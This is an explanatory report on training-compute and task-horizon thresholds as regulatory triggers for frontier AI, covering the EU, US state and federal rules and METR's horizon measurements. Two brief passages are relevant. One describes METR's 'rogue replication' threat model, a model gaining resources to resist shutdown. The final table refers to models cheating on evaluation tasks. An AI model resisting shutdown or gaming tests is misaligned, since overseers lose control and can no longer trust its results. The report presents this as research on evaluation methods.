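# Task horizon and training compute as triggers for regulating AI models

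## What do training compute and task horizon measure?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Task horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which the trained model succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. Either measure can serve as a trigger, the condition that subjects a model or its developer to a duty such as notifying a regulator or testing for dangerous abilities. The threshold is the value at which the duty begins to apply. Task horizon is the newer candidate for a trigger, and most laws now in force on advanced models rely on training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10^25 operations.

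A law on general-purpose AI needs a trigger because these models have no fixed purpose to regulate. Rules for medicines or lifts can start from what the product is for. A general-purpose model can both draft letters and write software, and the skill that helps a program's owner find a flaw also helps an attacker find it. Most such models are too weak to do large-scale harm, so nearly all the effort spent on a law that covered them all would be wasted. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) break the design of such a law into five linked choices: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, what value of the metric to use, and what to require of models above it. Training compute and task horizon are rival options for the metric.

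Nobody can measure a model's danger from the model alone, because the harm it leads to depends partly on its abilities and partly on the world around it: how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions absorb an attack. Heim and Koessler think direct estimates of risk would be the ideal basis for deciding on safeguards, but that the method is immature because there is little historical data and a vast number of scenarios to consider. Lawmakers therefore use a proxy, something easier to measure that tends to rise with danger.

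A proxy such as training compute can justify examining a model more closely but not much more, and the case for compute thresholds depends on that distinction. Heim and Koessler want the threshold to act as an initial filter. A developer whose model crossed it would have to report and run tests, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, takes the same position. Other fields also use initial filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

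Even testing a model closely may not show that it is dangerous. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it applied its safeguards for "High" biological and chemical capability to the reasoning version. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes this as a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI made that decision after testing the model, whereas a threshold on a proxy such as training compute or task horizon is triggered by much less information.

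Any such trigger will miss some dangerous models and needlessly catch some harmless ones. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases needless catches, and only a better proxy reduces both. The right balance depends on what duty being caught imposes. If the duty is to give notice and run a round of tests, a needless catch takes some money and staff time, so a low threshold is tolerable. If the duty is expensive or hard to undo, the threshold should be higher or the proxy better, and Heim and Koessler argue for both adjustments. Needless catches are also easier to discover than misses, because tests will usually show that a caught model was harmless, while a missed model may not be tested at all.

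### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The developer runs large amounts of data through the model in batches and, after each batch, adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Both steps count toward the total. Nearly all training today uses floating-point arithmetic, which handles numbers with fractional parts, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP.

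FLOP is a count of operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens the count to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's speed would then correspond to the car's speed. One Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with the same main title as Heim and Koessler's paper, set out two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the design of the model:

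C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. That costs roughly twice as much as the forward pass, so four more operations, and six in all for every parameter and every token. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens of training text:

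C = 6 × 10^11 × (1.67 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25 FLOP

which puts it right at the EU's threshold.

N counts only active parameters, the ones used to process a given token. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion of them on any one token therefore has the same C as the model in the example. The formula also leaves out some of the work, chiefly the part that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%, which is close enough for a threshold that lawmakers set in powers of ten.

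The other way starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, peaks near 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation, the share of that peak achieved in practice, is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips have to wait for data from memory and some calculations cannot begin until others have finished. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s together perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second and need about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10^25 FLOP. At 20% utilisation, the same training run would take about 58 days and cost more, but its training compute would still be 10^25 FLOP.

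Neither formula specifies which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first large training run, and not the fine-tuning that follows. The EU's law is broader and also mentions generating synthetic training data. Erben and colleagues would exclude experiments that the developer abandoned. None of these definitions includes inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer its users.

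Training compute also captures little about a model. Because C = 6ND, it depends only on the product of N and D, so a model half the size trained on twice as much text has the same training compute. Better data or a better training method can make a model much more capable without changing C.

### Task horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the task horizon as a way to compare models whose abilities differ too much for any one ordinary benchmark to measure them all. Most of the team worked at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR calls the measure the "time horizon" and has since published estimates for new models.

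The method begins with a suite of tasks. METR's suite consists mainly of self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. One of the short tasks, a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to rewrite part of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster.

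METR gets those times by paying skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can under much the same conditions as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. The professionals know the field but have never seen the particular project, so they are slower than someone who works on it every day. The horizon is therefore based on the speed of a skilled newcomer to the project.

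Next the AI attempts the same tasks. METR connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it work over many steps. It runs the model six times on each task, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

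What comes out is a cloud of success rates, high for short tasks and low for long ones, with plenty of scatter. METR fits a logistic curve to it, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

In this formula p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and h and β are two numbers that the fitting procedure chooses for each model so that the observed passes and fails become as likely as possible. The formula is easier to grasp in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

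p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the odds of success are even, so h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The slope β determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side equals 4, because an 80% chance of success means odds of four to one.

GPT-5 makes a convenient example, though models have moved on a long way since 2025. METR first put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Those two figures are enough to recover the slope:

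(137 / 25)^β = 4, so β = ln 4 / ln 5.48 ≈ 0.82

With a slope of 0.82, every doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. On this curve, GPT-5 has a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task and about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The slope also explains why the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter across the models they tested, and for GPT-5 it is five and a half times shorter. If a law specified "a task horizon of two hours" without a success rate, it would be unclear which horizon it meant.

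The same calculation at a 99% success rate gives GPT-5 a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not report horizons at such high success rates because they would require many more very short tasks and would be much more sensitive to a few broken tasks or to the choice of curve. In a review of its modelling choices, METR (2026) notes that models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and that the logistic curve fits these failures poorly.

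The hours in a task horizon are the hours a person would need, and they measure how difficult the task is. They don't measure how long an agent can run unattended, as the name might suggest, and an agent could run for days and achieve nothing without affecting its horizon. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so GPT-5 might finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one. Under METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times.

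GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two hours, but its success rate varies widely among tasks of about that length. Of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon estimate therefore depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January and revised some of the old ones, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The model was the same, and most such changes in estimates came from the tasks and random noise. Horizons may be very different outside software, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

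There is also some doubt about the scale itself. The logistic curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big an advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption and refitted the data for 26 AIs. They found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises close to linearly elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in the range where difficulty hardly changes. If tasks of 5 and 25 minutes are about equally hard for a model, its success rate will be about the same on both, which makes it hard to estimate exactly where its curve crosses 80%. Thresholds of several hours are less affected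 because difficulty rises more steadily there.

### An input and an output

Training compute is an input that the developer chooses and pays for, and can calculate from its plans without running the model. Task horizon is an output, so measuring it requires equipping a working model with tools and testing it. The compute used in a training run stays the same whatever anyone does with the model later. A horizon describes a model together with its scaffold and the task suite, and can change when either of those does.

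Training compute is also a less direct indicator of risk than task horizon. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of loose correlations in which more training compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting data), lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Task horizon measures capability, but at software work, and the abilities that worry lawmakers include helping to make biological weapons.

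Heim and Koessler judge a metric by how closely it follows risk, how easy it is to measure, how hard it is to evade, whether it is available before training and release, and whether outsiders can verify it. They also consider whether it rises with the cost of development, so that small developers escape the burden. A threshold written into law must also keep its meaning as algorithms and post-training improve. Heim and Koessler rated training compute above capability tests as a first filter, but the tests they had in mind in 2024 were benchmarks and red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proposed the task horizon a year later.

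## How do the EU and the United States use training-compute thresholds?

The EU's AI Act and the laws of California and New York all use training-compute thresholds, but with different legal effects. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable, but the developer may still argue that it poses no systemic risk. In California and New York, 10^26 FLOP is part of the definition of a frontier model, so nobody can use a model's capabilities to argue that it does or doesn't qualify. The White House uses neither threshold. Since June 2026, its main test for frontier models has been a classified benchmark of hacking ability.

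### The EU's presumption at 10^25

The AI Act puts general-purpose models in two tiers. Providers (usually the developers) of lower-tier models mostly have to do paperwork, such as technical documentation and a public summary of the training data. Providers of upper-tier models, those with "systemic risk", must also test the models, including by trying to provoke unwanted behavior, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

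The European Commission's *Article 51* (consolidated text of July 2026) places a model in the upper tier if suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, with no fixed level of skill or list of dangerous abilities. A model that met it easily in 2024 would be far behind the leading models now. A developer would also struggle to apply it in advance, because the result depends on what competitors release in the meantime.

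The compute threshold makes this standard workable by shifting the burden of proof. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of a model above the threshold then has to explain why the model should be exempt, whereas the Commission would otherwise have to show that each model was as capable as the best ones.

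Under the Act's preamble, cumulative compute includes all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. If a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 10^24 for generating training text with another model and 5 × 10^23 for fine-tuning, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. Heim and Koessler prefer to count only pre-training, which would put the same model under the threshold. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes used more than a third of the original training compute. For an original of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it could use up to 10^25 FLOP before taking on the provider's duties.

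Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the high-impact test or of learning that a model will meet it. The second date can come well before the model exists because, according to the preamble (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*), training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute up front.

When notifying the Commission, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model stays in the upper tier. The word "exceptionally" suggests that the drafters expected few of these rebuttals to succeed. The difficulty of rebuttal matters more as the best models move further past 10^25, because a growing share of the models just above the threshold will clearly not be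 among the most advanced. These models would not qualify under the definition alone, but the presumption keeps them in the upper tier until their providers persuade the Commission otherwise.

Below the compute threshold, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, and the types of input and output the model handles, such as biological sequences. The later criteria, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, cover benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its adaptability to new tasks, autonomy and access to tools. The last two criteria concern the model's reach. The law presumes a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access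 to the model, and the Commission may also consider the number of end-users.

The Annex gives these criteria no weights and, apart from the 10,000 users, no cut-offs, so the Commission has wide discretion. It could designate a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that was unusually good at attacking computer systems, even though a rule based only on compute would miss it. The Commission could already cite a task horizon as evidence under the criteria on evaluations and autonomy, although the Annex sets no minimum horizon. The provider of a designated model can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

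Lawmakers also expected the threshold to become outdated. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when technical changes such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The Commission does this by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it adopts itself but that Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) can block. They have three months to object and can extend that by another three. Changing the 10^25 threshold is therefore much quicker than passing a new regulation, but it still takes months after the Commission has decided.

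The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July, did not amend Article 51, Article 52 or Annex XIII. Its changes included postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems and banning systems that make non-consensual intimate images. It also rewrote the general article on delegated acts but kept the Commission's power over the thresholds. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes an extension.

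### From a federal order to state laws

The US threshold predates the EU's AI Act. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the federal government on their most powerful models. The order defined these models by their size and their performance at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public health. Until the Department of Commerce set technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because these models are much smaller than language models and raise more specific concerns. The order also covered large computing clusters, with a threshold in operations per second.

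Companies with models above the compute threshold had to report their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025.

By then 10^26 had also appeared in a California bill, SB 1047, which applied to models above that threshold that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which uses the same threshold, so the objection to compute as a proxy applies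 to it too. The two bills differ mainly in what they require of developers. SB 1047 would have required them to be able to shut their models down and exposed them to lawsuits over safety failures, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report information.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, unlike the preamble to the EU AI Act. A company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much compute itself, so a start-up that fine-tunes a large open-weight model with little compute is not covered.

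All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which developers can afford compliance staff, but a poor one to how dangerous their models are. A new laboratory with billions of dollars in investment and no revenue yet would escape the heavier duties however capable its model was.

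California's law has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal or designation, so it covers a harmless model above 10^26 and leaves out a dangerous one below it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider how early a developer could tell that it would be covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders could verify it. Heim and Koessler used some of the same criteria to compare metrics, and a metric like compute does well on them.

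New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in 2025 with a test based partly on what a model cost to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of an amendment. The amendment became law in March 2026 and aligned the state with California, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* found the scope of the two laws largely identical, although New York exempts universities engaged in research and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state. The Forum thinks this territorial limit could help the law survive a challenge under the constitutional doctrine that stops states from regulating commerce elsewhere. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

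Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, which compares the three state laws, identifies the act's main addition as a yearly compliance audit of large frontier developers by an independent third party. This makes the Illinois law the most demanding of the three for those developers.

Some models fall between the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and California's threshold of 10^26. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company would have to notify the European Commission about the model, but the model would not trigger any obligations under California's law.

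### Bills in Congress and the dispute over 10^25

Several federal bills would create a national trigger, but none has become law. The first to attract wide attention in 2026 was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft's definitions with those in state laws and lists three notable differences, none of which concerns the compute threshold. The difference that most affects coverage is that the draft counts a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeds $50 million, whereas the states use revenue only to identify large developers. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would therefore have duties in California but none under the draft. Developers with more than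 $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, much as in California, ArcaMax reported.

Most of the argument about the draft concerned preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. DLA Piper (2026) warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* that the draft could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so much state law. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In an otherwise favourable assessment, Policy Gradients explained that this bill too would preempt new state laws on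 audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

A public dispute over the compute threshold began in October, after Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft classified models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, a tenth of the American figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an X post in which David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. Sacks said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but objected that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most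 of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 7 million H100-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million. A well-funded start-up can pay $14 million, and the price falls as chips improve, so Sacks has a point about companies that train their own large models. His "most of Silicon Valley" is harder to believe, because most AI start-ups build on models that somebody else trained. Whether fine-tuning such a model would bring them under the law depends on how the law counts compute, a drafting question that California has already addressed.

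An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft in general terms, saying it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). There is still a fair case for the lower threshold of 10^25. Any company that offers such a model in Europe already has to count its compute against that threshold, so using it in the United States would add little measuring work and would catch models that 10^26 misses. A revenue floor like the one in the Great American AI Act would also protect small companies without changing the compute threshold, although it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

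Safety advocates, by contrast, criticized the draft for doing too little about the models it covered. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The draft would also never have allowed the department to set standards for what counts as safe. Because it would have displaced state laws too, only Congress could have tightened the rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would revise the bill. Hashim says the promised changes mainly concern the preemption language.

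The newest proposals would give the government more power over covered models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, which Jacobs described as a floor that states could build on (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A full discussion draft followed within weeks, along with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers the three bills would create, but not which models they would cover. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would place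 government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

Under a licensing law, a developer with a harmless model might have to hold back a product until an official approved it. Congress could copy the states' 10^26 threshold, but the states chose it to trigger much lighter duties. A licensing law that used it would at least need a rebuttal process like the EU's, so that developers could contest the classification.

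### The White House's classified test

The executive branch has meanwhile dropped compute as its test. On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that can find and exploit serious software flaws, President Trump signed an order on frontier models. The order applies to "covered frontier models", which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as systems with particularly advanced cybersecurity capabilities. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and decide what level of cyber capability puts a model in scope. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials.

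This trigger is based on capability, but only in hacking, so a model with alarming biological skills and mediocre hacking skills would not meet it. Secrecy makes the benchmark harder to game, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen, but it also makes planning difficult. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, pointed out that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" and that the definition seems likely to emerge from the classified process. Developers can discuss with the government whether a model is in scope, but they cannot work it out themselves, as they can with a FLOP count.

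Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create mandatory licensing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The government has pressured developers in other ways. It imposed export controls on Fable, the public version of Mythos, and told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

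A separate accord from September covers companies by name. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord is nonbinding. In early December the parties set deadlines for it, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Naming companies makes it clear who is covered without a metric, but a new developer is covered only if it agrees to sign.

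| Instrument | Threshold | What counts, and other conditions | What follows | How it can be updated | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | All training compute, including fine-tuning and synthetic data; the provider can rebut, and the Commission can designate models below the line | Notice within two weeks; testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Delegated act by the Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | In force |
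| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Integer or floating-point operations; separate line for computing clusters | Reports to the federal government | Technical conditions set by the Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Original training and the developer's later modifications; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency and incident reports; published risk framework for large developers | Yearly recommendations by a state department, then legislation | In force since January 2026 |
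| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Close to California's scope; research universities exempt; link to New York needed | Published safety protocols and incident reports | Legislation | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Covers frontier developers, with a separate tier for large ones | Heavier duties for the large tier | Published safety protocols and incident reports; yearly independent audits for large developers | Legislation | Signed July 2026 |
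| Great American AI Act | Close to the state definitions | Revenue above $50 million to be covered at all; more duties above $500 million | Published safety frameworks for large developers | Legislation, if enacted | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act grew out of it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 10^25 FLOP | Training compute | Outside evaluation; Commerce can ask a court to block a model | Legislation, if enacted | Leaked October 2026; revision promised |
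| Executive order of June 2026 | Classified level of cyber capability | Results on a classified benchmark; the NSA director decides | Voluntary early access for the government | Agencies maintain the benchmark | In force |

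## Where are task-horizon triggers used, and what would a legal one have to specify?

No known law or bill uses a task horizon as its trigger. Legislators who wanted a trigger other than training compute have often used financial thresholds. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 sorts developers into tiers partly by what they earn and spend. According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the large tier starts at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in qualifying spending, and the very large tier starts at $5 billion in revenue plus $10 billion in qualifying spending. Executive Order 14110 relied partly on capability but set no numerical threshold for it. According to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the order's definition also included models that someone could easily modify to perform well at dangerous tasks.

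A task horizon could still enter the law indirectly. The European Commission could cite one as evidence under Annex XIII. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have developers disclose the thresholds they use to identify critical risks and how they judge whether a model has reached one. A developer could choose a task horizon as such a threshold, and one company has already used something similar.

### Anthropic's checkpoint of 2 to 8 hours

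From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's voluntary safety policy contained a trigger based on task length. One of the dangerous capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards under the policy was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. That ability is hard to test directly, so Anthropic (2024) added a checkpoint that a model would reach earlier, the ability to perform "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" autonomously. If a model fell short of the checkpoint, Anthropic could rule out the research capability without testing for it.

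Reaching the checkpoint obliged Anthropic to test for the research capability itself, publish an update, and aim to have its "ASL-3" security standard, which protects models against theft by most non-state attackers, in place or nearly so. It didn't by itself require the full safeguards. Anthropic had earlier treated autonomy as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* quotes the boundary Anthropic used for Claude 3, which was passing at least half of a set of tasks, with one success in ten attempts counting as a pass. Anthropic dropped the automatic trigger in 2024 because it no longer thought abilities at that level required ASL-3. The checkpoint that replaced it worked much like the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend for compute.

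The wording was loose, because Anthropic gave no success rate or task suite and did not define a "wide range". An appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) did specify that the tasks should take a "domain expert" 2 to 8 hours and could be precursors to automated AI research or to a model replicating itself. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. On METR's fitted curve, the model would complete more than half of two-hour tasks and fewer than half of eight-hour ones, so reasonable people could disagree about whether it had reached the checkpoint. A company can settle that question for itself, but a regulator would have to defend its answer against a developer's lawyers.

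Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research do not include a task length. The research threshold now depends on whether models could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers, or whether AI progress accelerates dramatically. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and suggests that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties may be sensible. The old checkpoint would be such a threshold if someone supplied its missing details.

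### METR's 20 hours

METR has used task horizons to argue that particular models are safe enough. In November 2025 it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. One danger it considered was that AI might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other, which METR calls rogue replication, was that a model might acquire the resources to run independently of humans and resist being shut down.

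Both dangers could arise inside a company before it releases a model, so METR estimated an upper bound on the task horizon OpenAI's models might reach over the next six months. It resampled its data many times and calculated a current horizon and growth rate from each sample. It then assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, and projected each sample forward to April 2026. The 97.5th percentile of these projections was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most other ways of extrapolating the trend would give less than 20 hours, and judged that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for either danger.

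METR reasoned that speeding up research tenfold would require almost full automation with minimal oversight, because engineers who review and correct AI-written code in detail often spend more than a tenth of the time they would have needed to write it. It considered this implausible for a model that fails half of its 20-hour tasks. METR had also seen agents do much worse in messy real settings than in its tests. It had reached similar conclusions about GPT-5 that August. OpenAI published a summary of that assessment alongside its own tests of whether the model could help to improve AI.

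METR thus considered 20 hours tolerable, and its November report gave no number for the higher level at which it would become concerned. A legislator should also hesitate to borrow the figure because METR's assessment left out misuse, including help with biological and chemical weapons. A 20-hour threshold may not be enforceable with METR's task suite, because METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

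### How the rules of the test move the result

If a statute specified only "a task horizon of three hours", the testing method could determine whether a model was covered. The variations in METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max show how much the method matters for a single model.

| Rule | Horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Above three hours? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method, 50% success | 2 h 42 min | No |
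| Leave out seven tasks that METR found faulty | 3 h 28 min | Yes |
| Count cheating as success | about 3 h 50 min | Yes |
| Leave out the faulty tasks and count cheating as success | about 5 h 15 min | Yes |
| Use OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on a slightly different set of tasks | under 1 h | No |
| Require 80% success | about 30 min | No |
| Use the lower end of the 95% confidence interval | 1 h 15 min | No |
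| Use the upper end of the 95% confidence interval | 5 h 50 min | Yes |

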